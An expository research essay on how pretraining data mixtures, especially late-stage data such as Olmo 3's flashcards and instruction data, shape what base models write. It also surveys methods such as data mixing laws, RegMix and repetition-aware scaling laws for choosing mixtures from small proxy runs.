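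Many developers change the data mixture during the final drop in learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for holding back question-and-answer pairs and chats until then. There is seldom enough of this material to matter among trillions of tokens, even when language models generate more of it. It also strongly affects benchmark scores, which could have confounded their comparisons of other data sources.

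The table shows how Olmo 3's mixture changed. The late-stage figures group the published counts by type of text.

| Type of text | Main stage, share of tokens | Late stage, share of tokens | Late stage, share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Mathematics | 3.4% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | none | none |
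| Questions and answers | none added | 13.9% | 54.2% |
| Instructions with responses | none added | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Worked reasoning | none added | 8.3% | 1.4% |

Questions and answers make up about a seventh of the late-stage tokens but more than half of the documents. Most of these documents come from one dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards. The developers had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The dataset has 101 million documents of about 58 tokens each, and it accounts for 5.9% of the late-stage tokens and 43% of the documents.

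By the mixture argument, a model that matched the late stage alone would write one of these flashcards in 43% of its unprompted samples. If it gave every document in the two stages equal weight, the figure would be about 2.5%. The true figure is probably between the two, though the developers then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, which should lower the figure. Luo and colleagues' estimates for Olmo 3 don't show how common the flashcards are, because none of their six labels was for exam questions.

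Some of the late data resembles tests because it comes from tests. The developers generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Flan, an older instruction dataset in the mixture, consists largely of benchmark questions inserted into templates. The developers searched the late-stage data for the benchmarks they used and deleted the matches, including more than 60,000 training examples from one reading test. They focused on this stage because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

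### Why recent data can outweigh its share

A simplified model shows how the learning rate and the order of the data interact. Let $\beta_t$ be the probability, after step t, that the language model starts an unprompted text from a given source, and let $\alpha_t$ be that source's share of the documents in batch t. Suppose each step moves the probability a fraction $r_t$ of the way towards the current share, with $r_t$ proportional to the learning rate:

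$$\beta_t = (1 - r_t)\,\beta_{t-1} + r_t\,\alpha_t$$

After T steps, the weight of batch s in the final probability is

$$r_s \prod_{t=s+1}^{T} (1 - r_t)$$

Late batches have a smaller factor $r_s$, because the learning rate is lower, but a larger product, because fewer steps remain to overwrite what the model learned from them. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the very last batches have hardly any influence, and the most influential data comes somewhat earlier.

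Let W be the combined weight of the late-stage batches. A model that had seen no flashcards before the late stage would write them in 43% × W of its samples, or about 21% if W is one half. Real networks are much more complicated than a running average, and nobody can work out W from the length of the stage alone.

The Danish version of Comma gives a rough idea of how large W can be. Two-thirds of its last 30 billion training tokens came from a Danish corpus, and most of its unprompted text was in Danish. If "most" means more than half, and Danish had about the same share of documents as of tokens, W was at least 75% for this stage, which made up about 1.5% of training. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.7, which exaggerates whatever is most common, so the true W may have been lower.

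Olmo 3's developers tested many datasets with short training runs that they call microanneals. They usually mixed 5 billion tokens of the candidate data with 5 billion tokens of web pages and trained on the mix while lowering the learning rate. One run, with 5 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics, raised accuracy by 38.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The comparison was with the model before the run, so part of the gain may come from lowering the learning rate.

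### Experiments on data order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared three versions of Olmo 2 at each of two sizes. The versions trained on the same data, but the last 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the pretraining data, were in a different random order for each. The researchers generated 640 tokens from one version, in short pieces, and measured how probable this text was under all three. It was more probable under the version that generated it, with a median p-value of about 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter model, though the p-values varied widely between trials.

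Changing the order of the last 1% of the training data changes a model's output enough to detect in a page or two of text. That alone doesn't show that recent data has more influence, because a model usually assigns its own text a higher probability than a slightly different model does.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models tended to give higher probabilities to passages that appeared later in their training data. The correlation between a passage's probability and its position in training was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the effect could be detected only across a very large number of passages. Text generated by a Pythia model also shared more eight-token phrases with recent training batches than with old ones, but the researchers needed millions of generated tokens to detect this reliably.

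These correlations are tiny, but the developers had shuffled the data. Recent batches contained the same mix of sources as earlier ones, so training on them shouldn't have changed the kinds of documents the model wrote. A late stage like Olmo 3's also changes the sources, so its effect should be much easier to see.

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each person's turn begins and ends. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues included these tokens in the instruction data for a microanneal. This unintentionally taught the resulting base models to write the tokens in their answers to test questions. The grading program could no longer parse the answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.4% to zero. When the developers wrote the same chat layout in ordinary characters, accuracy was 46.0%. They concluded that the damage came from introducing tokens the model had never seen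 in pretraining. In the final mixture, they separated the messages with blank lines instead.

The late stage can also teach a model a new document format. Half of the files in one of Olmo 3's late-stage code datasets had their middle section moved to the end, so the model learned to fill a gap between two pieces of code. On tests of this skill, a model trained on the final mixture scored 31.7, while one whose late stage left out code, mathematics and worked reasoning scored 0.1.

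### The most likely text from seven models

Greedy decoding from the boundary token sometimes produces text that looks like data added late in training. Decoded this way in 2024, the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question. The question defined three variables in terms of one another and asked which of three numbers was closest to the last variable, and the model gave the right answer. Microsoft's phi-3 wrote a question about editing text files, followed by a chatbot-style response. Mistral's base model, by contrast, wrote a travel article about the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

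Llama 3's question may well come from exam data that Meta added to the pretraining mixture, but it could also come from an ordinary pretraining source. It closely follows the style of DeepMind's collection of computer-generated arithmetic problems, which was already in the Pile, a dataset from 2020. These problems also have very uniform openings, which greedy decoding favours, so they could become the most likely text even if they made up a small part of the corpus.

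Other models show that the method misses late-stage data. JetMoE's developers described adding instruction data near the end of training, but the model's most likely text was the start of a C program, listing the libraries it needs. A version of Mistral's model that other developers had fine-tuned on instructions wrote a guide to building a birdhouse. An early Olmo model trained on Flan near the end wrote a programming question in the style of Stack Exchange, a common pretraining source. Google's Gemma only repeated its beginning-of-sequence token.

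This kind of reading takes seconds and can suggest what to look for, but several thousand samples at temperature 1 would be a much better test for exam questions.

### 256,000 samples from neutral prompts

Kwon and Zou collected samples on this scale, though from chat and reasoning models. They generated 16,000 texts from each of 16 models, which came from four families and had 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each text started from one of 36 neutral prompts, six in each of six styles, including conversational openings, phrases that introduce step-by-step reasoning, and punctuation marks alone.

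GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in the study, then labelled each text with a broad subject and a narrower one. The researchers left out the 3.8% of texts it couldn't label. To check for bias, they had models from Anthropic and Google relabel about 33,000 of the texts. All three models gave the same broad subject for 63.3% of them. The percentages changed a little with the labelling model, but the main differences between the families remained.

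| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about programming or mathematics | 51.7% | 19.9% | lowest of the four | 22.7% |
| Texts about religion | under 0.05% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Programming texts at an advanced or expert level | 68.2% | 56.4% | 27.6% | 35.7% |

Llama wrote most often about literature, and also often about psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen wrote so many multiple-choice exam questions that they formed a separate cluster when the researchers plotted the texts by meaning. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's developers trained it on large amounts of exam data. This fits Liu, Chen and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5's base models answered every bare mathematics question they received.

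The style of the prompt somewhat affected the topic of the text. Mathematics and programming were among the most common topics when the prompt was a conversational opening, a reasoning phrase or punctuation, while prompts that sounded like the start of an article led more often to medicine and biology. The choice of prompts within a style made little difference.

About 6.8% of all the texts ended in degenerate repetition, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. DeepSeek's loops began after about 3,000 characters on average, compared with more than 6,000 for Qwen and GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS mostly repeated short formatting marks, and its repeated phrases averaged 42 characters, while Qwen's averaged 250.

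Phrases that sound like a chatbot, such as "feel free to" and "let me know", appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's loops and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Phrases that announce a final answer appeared in 6.1% of Qwen's loops and 4.5% of Llama's. Llama also produced links to social media accounts or email addresses in an estimated 0.78% of cases, which raised privacy concerns. Many of the links were invalid, but one text contained working links to someone's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

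These figures all come from models that had been through post-training, not from base models. Kwon and Zou list all 16 as instruct, reasoning or hybrid models. The researchers left out the chat template, which normally marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Without it, the models wrote varied documents instead of asking what the user wanted. But leaving out the template doesn't restore the base model, because post-training has already changed the weights.

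Post-training may well explain some of the results. One text from GPT-OSS contains several possible approaches to a programming competition problem, followed by a plan for an implementation. It resembles the worked reasoning that developers train such models to produce. The polite phrases in the loops also suggest training on conversations.

Pretraining may still explain part of the pattern. Kwon and Zou scored how similar the distributions of subjects were for each pair of models, with 1 meaning identical. The instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B scored 0.93, even though their developers trained them for different styles of response. The two versions presumably share a base model, which could account for the similarity, but they may also share post-training data. Running the same 36 prompts on the base versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek would separate the two explanations.

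Kwon and Zou also found that the subjects a model writes about most often don't reliably indicate which subjects it performs well on. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of any family, but they say it does not necessarily perform worse on legal benchmarks. They give no scores for this comparison, and it covers only one field. The mixture argument would still predict their conclusion, because a model can learn a rare source well but seldom produce similar text without a prompt.

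### AI-written text in web crawls

A base model can also learn to write like an assistant from ordinary web pages, since people publish chatbot conversations and use chatbots to write articles. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data come from crawls up to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Olmo 3's quality filter may have increased the share of such text, because the developers' examples of good text included two large collections of chatbot conversations.

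*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases that chatbots use about themselves. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs in Dolma, the corpus for earlier Olmo models, but is about 10,000 times as frequent in post-training data. "I am an AI" occurs in both pretraining corpora and is nearly three times as frequent in Dolma as in the Pile. The paper concludes that pretraining text depicts machines that speak, while in post-training text the machine is the speaker.

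In another of the paper's counts, "I don't have time" outnumbers "I don't have feelings" by 96 to 1 in the Pile and 125 to 1 in Dolma. Chatbots had evidently not changed this part of English by the time the Dolma team collected its text, though later crawls may differ. Phrase counts also miss most AI-written text, because a chatbot's article seldom contains a phrase that identifies its source, so they give only a lower limit on the amount of such text.

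Even rare documents can affect what a model writes. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* cites Anthropic's published description of Claude 4, which reports that an early version of the model sometimes wrote text resembling publicly available transcripts from a well-known paper on AI deception. The post also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek's V3.1 base model was prompted to write conversations between people and an AI assistant, to see what idea of an assistant it had picked up.

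Researchers who need a base model without such influences have to use an older one. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) studied how well models continue the style of a 500-word extract in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They regard OpenAI's davinci-002 as their cleanest base model, because they can't rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it lacks radioactive contamination.

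### What base models mean by an assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched two base models for the character that chat models play. They recorded a chat model's activations while it answered questions normally and while it played 275 roles, such as an editor or a ghost. The difference between the average activations in these two conditions is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. They then pushed the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along this direction and had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to".

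As the researchers steered the base models' activations more strongly, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds the association with being an AI. The opening phrases they gave the models suit a person describing a job, which may have steered the models towards human professions. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a base model calls itself an AI without changes to its activations.

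Base models also seem to lack abilities that would make the assistant more than a character in a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that some chat models can recognise text they wrote, while base models can't. A base model that writes "I am an AI assistant" is probably continuing a kind of document it has seen, as it would if it wrote "I am a nurse".

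### Telling web text from deliberate instruction data

How often a base model writes like an assistant depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose one training document in 100,000 is a chatbot conversation, and a chat-style prompt is a million times as likely to open a chatbot conversation as any other document. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document with this opening is a chatbot conversation are 10 to 1, so the model would answer the prompt like an assistant about 91% of the time. Given only the boundary token, it would write like an assistant in about one sample in 100,000. Frequent assistant-like text without a prompt is therefore much stronger evidence that developers added conversations on purpose than assistant-like answers to chat-style prompts are.

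Dates can also help, because a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release can't have learned its habits from pages about ChatGPT. The layout of a later model's output may give a clue. One of the loops that Kwon and Zou collected from DeepSeek contained a mathematics question and its solution in a file format that developers use for training data, with one entry labelled as coming from a human and the other from "gpt". The model may have memorised this example or invented it, but either way it had probably seen the format in training. Such files are also available on the public web, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek's developers chose to include them.

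A model's statements about its identity can also give clues about its training data. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* notes that K3 also gives version names for Claude that include a release date, which Claude never uses about itself. Copied conversations are thus an unlikely source. The names do appear in the technical records that accompany Claude's responses to other programs, and Anthropic reports that Moonshot trained on millions of exchanges with Claude. But they also occur in public computer code, which makes them weaker evidence on their own. K3 is a chat model, but the same reasoning applies to base models.

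### Checkpoints from before the late stage

Comparing a model from before and after its late stage avoids most of this guesswork. In January 2026, Arcee AI released three versions of its 398-billion-parameter Trinity Large. According to the *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* model card, that version is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into training, before the learning rate began to fall, and was trained without any instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on all 17 trillion tokens, including the late stage, and a third version has had light post-training. Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large*, its account of the project, that many people would consider TrueBase a true base model.

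Sampling from the two base versions, starting from the boundary token, would show how much the unprompted text changed. It wouldn't completely isolate the effect of the late stage, because the later version also had trillions more tokens of ordinary training.

Even before the late stages, a model can have trained on plenty of the material that developers favour in them. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a smaller model from before its late stage, had already trained on significant amounts of mathematics and code, according to its card. Mathematics or code in this model's output is therefore not evidence of late-stage data.

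ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made a closer comparison possible in August 2025 by releasing two 36-billion-parameter base models, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) reports scores for both. The instruction data raised accuracy on MATH from 61.3% to 81.7% but hardly changed accuracy on the MMLU exam questions (from 84.8% to 84.9%). Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, fell from 35.2% to 31.7%. These scores don't measure what either model writes without a prompt, but anyone with enough computing power can test that on the released models.

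Trinity-Large-TrueBase was trained without instruction data, but it has probably seen a great deal of text written by other language models. DatologyAI, which supplied the data for Trinity Large, generated trillions of tokens of rewritten web pages for Arcee's models.

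## Predicting a model's loss from its training mixture

Comparing ByteDance's two base models shows the effect of a change in data, but only after both were trained. Developers have to choose a mixture before a large run starts, and it isn't practical to train the full model on every candidate. The simplest rule is to sample each source in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues' survey of data mixing describes this as a strong baseline that is often not the best mixture. To do better, researchers look for a formula that predicts a model's loss from each source's share of the training data. They fit the formula to results from small proxy models, then use it to choose the mixture for a large one.

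### The data mixing law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this formula:

$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

$L_i$ is the model's loss on held-out text from source *i*, and $r_j$ is source *j*'s share of the training tokens. The other letters are constants, which researchers fit to the results of training runs separately for each model size and amount of training.

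The floor, $c_i$, is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. It includes the entropy of the text and whatever a model of that size can't learn in that much training. The scale, $k_i$, sets how much of the loss depends on the mixture. The constant $t_{ij}$ describes how source *j* affects the loss on source *i*. Training on *j* lowers that loss if $t_{ij}$ is negative and raises it if $t_{ij}$ is positive.

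Suppose that for encyclopedia articles c = 2.0, k = 1.5 and t = −1.2 for the articles' own share, and that the other sources have no effect. With a 10% share, the loss is 2.0 + 1.5 × exp(−0.12), or about 3.33. With a 30% share, it is about 3.05, and with a 50% share, about 2.82. The second drop is smaller because each 20-point increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above c. A model trained only on encyclopedia articles would still have a loss of about 2.45.

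The extra 20 points have to come from another source, which may also have lowered the loss. If they replace academic papers, and papers have a t of −0.5 for encyclopedia articles, the loss falls by half as much. A source with a negative t can therefore still raise the loss if it replaces one with a more negative t. Since the shares sum to one, adding the same number to every t only rescales k, so the predictions depend on the differences between the t values.

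Ye and colleagues developed the formula by starting with two sources, code from GitHub and web pages from the Pile. When they subtracted a constant from the loss and took the logarithm, the result changed linearly with the source's share. They then added books, trained models on 32 mixtures of the three sources, fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have been off by 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

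Another formula, with a separate exponential for each source, did about as well, but the researchers preferred theirs because it has fewer constants. They note that many formulas would work, since each source's share lies between 0 and 1 and a new mixture usually falls between ones already tried. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the exponential form in particular.

When Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad parts of the Pile, most sources mainly affected the loss on their own kind of text. But training on dialogue also helped with web text, while training on code and mathematics made the model worse at prose. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a theory that could explain both effects. In this theory, sources share basic skills, so training on one can help with another, but they also require specialised skills that compete for the model's limited capacity.

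### From small runs to a large one

Fitting the law directly to a large model would require training it on many mixtures, so Ye and colleagues trained smaller ones, with 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters. They trained each size on 20 mixtures of RedPajama, an open corpus, for 30 billion tokens per run. They extended each run's loss curve to estimate the loss after 100 billion tokens, then used the four sizes to estimate the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters. They fitted the mixing law to the resulting 20 predictions and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

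The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture matched the final loss of a model trained on RedPajama's default mixture in 73% as many steps. The researchers estimate that the model trained on the default mixture would need 48% more steps to match the final loss of the model trained on the chosen mixture.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the small proxy models used about six times as much computation as the run they were meant to improve. The method saves computation only if the final run is much larger, which makes the extrapolation longer and riskier.

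*Chameleon* (2025) describes a method that uses a single proxy model and about a hundredth of the compute. Its mixture gave lower perplexity than Ye and colleagues' on books and web pages, but higher perplexity on code and scientific papers. Ye and colleagues chose their proportions for a different corpus, so the comparison is loose.

### RegMix and the size of proxy models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, assumed that if one mixture beats another in a tiny model, it also does so in a large one, so they did not extrapolate. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, using random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. They then fitted a regression model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the loss on web pages from each source's share of the mixture. The regression model can score a million hypothetical mixtures in under ten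 seconds, and the researchers averaged the best 100 to get their final mixture.

To test the ranking, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, using new mixtures. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.971, compared with 0.880 for linear regression. Training the 512 small models took about 2% as much compute as training one of these larger ones. Training more small models improved the predictions more than training each one for longer. With the same total compute, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 trained on 0.8 billion.

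This result is impressive and took little compute, but the method predicts only which mixture will have the lowest loss, while the mixing law predicts the loss itself. Part of the ranking was presumably easy to predict, because mixtures with more web pages should have a lower loss on web pages.

Liu and colleagues also doubt that simple laws can capture how sources interact. When they plotted the loss on each of the 17 sources against that source's share of the mixture, most of the plots showed no clear line. But these plots don't test Ye and colleagues' formula, because it uses the shares of all the sources.

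The assumption that the ranking of mixtures stays constant is also in doubt. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the ranking changed with model size and training length, so they extrapolate first. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption while developing the method behind Olmo 3's mixture. They trained proxy models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of 24 web topics. The rank correlation between the proxies and the larger models was 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies and above 0.89 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more.

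These results may not contradict RegMix as directly as they seem to. The Olmo researchers scored each model by the probability it assigned to correct answers on 52 tasks, and a tiny model may rank mixtures well for web text but badly for mathematics. Larger proxies are still the safer choice, and the researchers settled on ones with 30 million parameters.

They also found that the number of proxy models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Their rule is three per source plus three more, or 75 for the 24 topics. The best regression method depended on how many proxies they had trained, which helps explain why earlier papers each recommended a different one. Ye and colleagues' formula did best overall.

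Developers keep adding and revising datasets, and each change could require a new set of proxy models. The Olmo researchers therefore froze the proportions among the sources that hadn't changed and recalculated only the rest. Over five updates, this achieved 95% of the improvement gained by recalculating every proportion after each update, with 74% fewer proxy runs.

### Laws that include model size and token count

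Ye and colleagues need separate formulas for the mixture, the model's size and the length of training. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, combined them. Their simpler version, the additive law, predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i\, r_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

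The first term is a constant, the second depends only on the mixture, and the last two shrink as the model and its training data grow. Because the mixture affects only the second term, the best mixture is the same for every model size. In a second version, the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

The researchers fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens from the seven sources of SlimPajama. They then used the laws to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on new mixtures of up to 150 billion tokens. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual loss.

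| Source | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources, although its average error was slightly higher because of Wikipedia. An error of 4.45% is large because, on a loss of 2.0, it is about 0.09, nearly a third of the improvement from tripling a share in the encyclopedia example.

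Shukor and colleagues used the additive law to choose two mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models, one to minimize average loss on the seven sources and the other to minimize loss on OpenHermes, a set of instructions and responses. Each model had a lower loss on its own target than the other model did, and also beat models trained on equal shares and on SlimPajama's standard proportions. The small runs used about four times as much computation as one 7-billion-parameter run. Later tests suggest that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough to fit the laws, so a developer could use less computation.

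Newer papers report further improvements. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier laws extrapolate poorly to large models, and proposes a law in which the effect of the mixture varies with model size. Its largest test model has 55 billion parameters but uses only 1.2 billion of them for each token. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* bases a law on its own theory and reports that mixtures chosen with this law led to lower perplexity than those chosen with RegMix, the exponential law or the additive law.

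### How Meta chose Llama 3's mixture

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used small runs to choose the training mixture for a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta first trained a classifier to sort web pages by the kind of information they contain, and used it to reduce categories that are too common on the web, such as arts and entertainment. It then trained several small models on a candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do on that mixture, and repeated this for other candidates. Finally, it trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and checked that model's scores on several benchmarks.

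Llama 3's final mixture had roughly 50% of its tokens in general knowledge, 25% in mathematics and reasoning, 17% in code and 8% in languages other than English. Meta's categories describe the text's subject and Olmo 3's describe its source, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. A web page with a worked proof could count as mathematics in Meta's figures and as an ordinary web page in Olmo 3's. The large share of mathematics makes it less surprising that the most likely text from Llama 3 8B was an arithmetic question. Meta says it kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data it used at the end of training.

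Meta's paper gives the final proportions but no losses for the candidates it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much the experiments improved on a sensible guess. The extrapolation was long. In the related experiments Meta used to choose the model's size, the largest run took 10²² operations, and training the final model took 3,800 times as many.

For small, specialised datasets, Meta used a test that needed less compute. It took an 8-billion-parameter model that was halfway through training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens while lowering its learning rate to zero. The new dataset made up 30% of these tokens and the usual mixture the other 70%. This test resembles the microanneals that Olmo 3's developers ran, and it meant Meta didn't have to train a full set of small models for every candidate dataset.

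### Why small runs misjudge scarce sources

A small run repeats scarce sources less than a large run with the same mixture. Suppose a developer has 117 million tokens of excellent encyclopedia articles and gives them half of the mixture. A test run of 234 million tokens uses each article once, while a full run of 3.74 billion tokens uses each one 16 times. The test run can make the 50% share look ideal, even if 16 passes would harm the final model.

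In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on mixtures of WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens, and web pages from FineWeb. For each training length, they varied the web share in steps of five percentage points to find the one that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText.

For the largest model, the best mixture in the full run was 85% web pages and 15% WikiText, which used each WikiText article about five times. The best mixture in the shortest runs, which had a sixteenth of the tokens, was off by 85 percentage points, so it must have been pure WikiText. In the full run, that mixture would have used each article 32 times.

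The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the run. If the full run has T tokens, the scarce source has n tokens and its share is h, the model goes through it Th/n times. A test run with a sixteenth of the training tokens and a sixteenth of the articles repeats them equally often:

$$\frac{(T/16)\,h}{n/16} = \frac{Th}{n}$$

The table gives the error in the predicted web share, in percentage points. For "Two lengths", the researchers also ran tests with an eighth of the tokens and extended the trend in a straight line.

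| Parameters | One length, all of WikiText | One length, a sixteenth of WikiText | Two lengths, all of WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 | 6 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 | 3 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 | 13 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 | 9 |

Matching the repetition greatly reduced the error for every model except the smallest. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText apparently contained too few different articles for it to learn from. Results were similar when PubMed abstracts replaced WikiText.

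As the last column shows, developers can also correct for changes in the best share by running tests of two lengths, without shrinking the data. For the largest model, this was as accurate as a single matched test. It uses about three times as much computation, because the two tests together take 19% of a full run for each mixture, compared with 6% for the single test. Matching the repetition therefore mainly saves computation, which matters when a full run costs millions of dollars.

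One matched length was no longer enough when two sources were scarce. For a 757-million-parameter model trained on WikiText, PubMed and FineWeb, the prediction from one matched length put the best share of web pages at 85%, when it was actually 65%. Adding a second matched length corrected the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues measured loss only on the scarce sources, so a mixture that is best by their measure could be poor for code or everyday web text. They say that no published method they know of accounts for how often each source is repeated when predicting a mixture. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that their laws assume an endless supply of new text. The method behind Olmo 3's mixture simply rules out any mixture that would repeat a source too many times.

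### How often a mixture can repeat scarce text

Researchers need to know how much a second or tenth pass over the same text helps before they can include repetition in a mixing law. A common rule, based on 2023 work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, is that training on the same text for up to about four passes is nearly as good as training on new text. That rule came from experiments that repeated the entire training set. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied mixtures in which only one source repeats.

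More than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, combined a limited amount of text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with plenty of English web pages. The loss on German fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. Results were best with as many as 15 to 20 passes through the German text, several times the usual limit. The constant supply of new English text seems to keep the model from memorising the German.

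This is more than the five passes that worked best for Zhou and colleagues' larger models, but the two results are probably consistent. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes rises with longer training, and they trained for about 100 tokens per parameter, compared with three to five for Zhou and colleagues' two largest models.

Their law replaces the scarce source's token count with an effective count. If the source has U different tokens and the model goes through them r times, they count as

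$$U\Big(1 + R\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R}\big)\Big)$$

where R is a constant that the researchers fit. If R is 10, five passes are worth 4.3 passes of new text and 20 are worth 9.5, and no number of passes is ever worth more than 11.

The researchers estimated how much training each law would waste by recommending the wrong share. The median waste was 26% of the training tokens with their law and 88% with a version that treats repeated text as new. The advantage was much smaller when they predicted the largest model's losses from those of smaller ones. On German, their law explained 65% of the variation, compared with 59% for the version without repetition. Accounting for repetition evidently improves predictions more for longer training than for larger models.

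In the same study, adding slightly worse documents lowered the loss more than repeating the best ones many more times, which is a reason for developers to loosen their quality filters. The researchers used the DCLM filter to select a high-quality source and measured the loss on text like the filter's good examples. The top 1% of documents contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best mixture with these documents had a loss of 2.80. With a wider selection that reached down to the top 10%, the best loss was 2.33.

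### Small runs and the learning rate

The training settings of proxy models can also change which data looks best. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the DCLM corpus with a version with more duplicates removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the original corpus at one learning rate, but better on the stricter version at a slightly higher rate. Developers might reasonably choose either rate.

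Researchers usually train every proxy model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but developers adjust the final model's settings to suit its data. Wang and colleagues therefore asked which dataset would do best if each were trained with its own best settings. To predict this, they train the proxies with a learning rate far below normal. When the training steps are tiny, a dataset's score depends mainly on whether it pushes the model in a useful direction, and much less on how well the step size suits it.

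Researchers tested proxy models trained with a tiny learning rate on 23 datasets that differed in sources, filtering and deduplication. The dataset ranking from a 125-million-parameter proxy had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model. When the proxy was trained at a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. A proxy trained at the tiny rate learns very little, so its loss is useful for ranking datasets but not for predicting the final model's loss.

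Some methods avoid proxies by adjusting the mixture during the large run. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded that earlier methods gave inconsistent results because they relied on inaccurate estimates of how the loss responds to each source's share. Their method measures this response throughout training and adjusts the proportions as it changes.

### What a lower loss leaves out

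All of these methods aim for a low loss, partly because models with a lower loss tend to score better on benchmarks. But a lower loss on encyclopedia articles doesn't mean the model will write more of them. Researchers measure the loss on real articles, so it mostly reflects how well the model continues an article that has already been started. Only the loss on the opening words depends much on how often the model would start one itself.

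If a model started articles a tenth as often, its loss on articles of the length found in Olmo 3's mixture would rise by only about 0.004 per token. The smallest error in Shukor and colleagues' predictions is 0.31%, or about 0.008 on a loss of 2.5, so even their most accurate prediction couldn't reveal this change.

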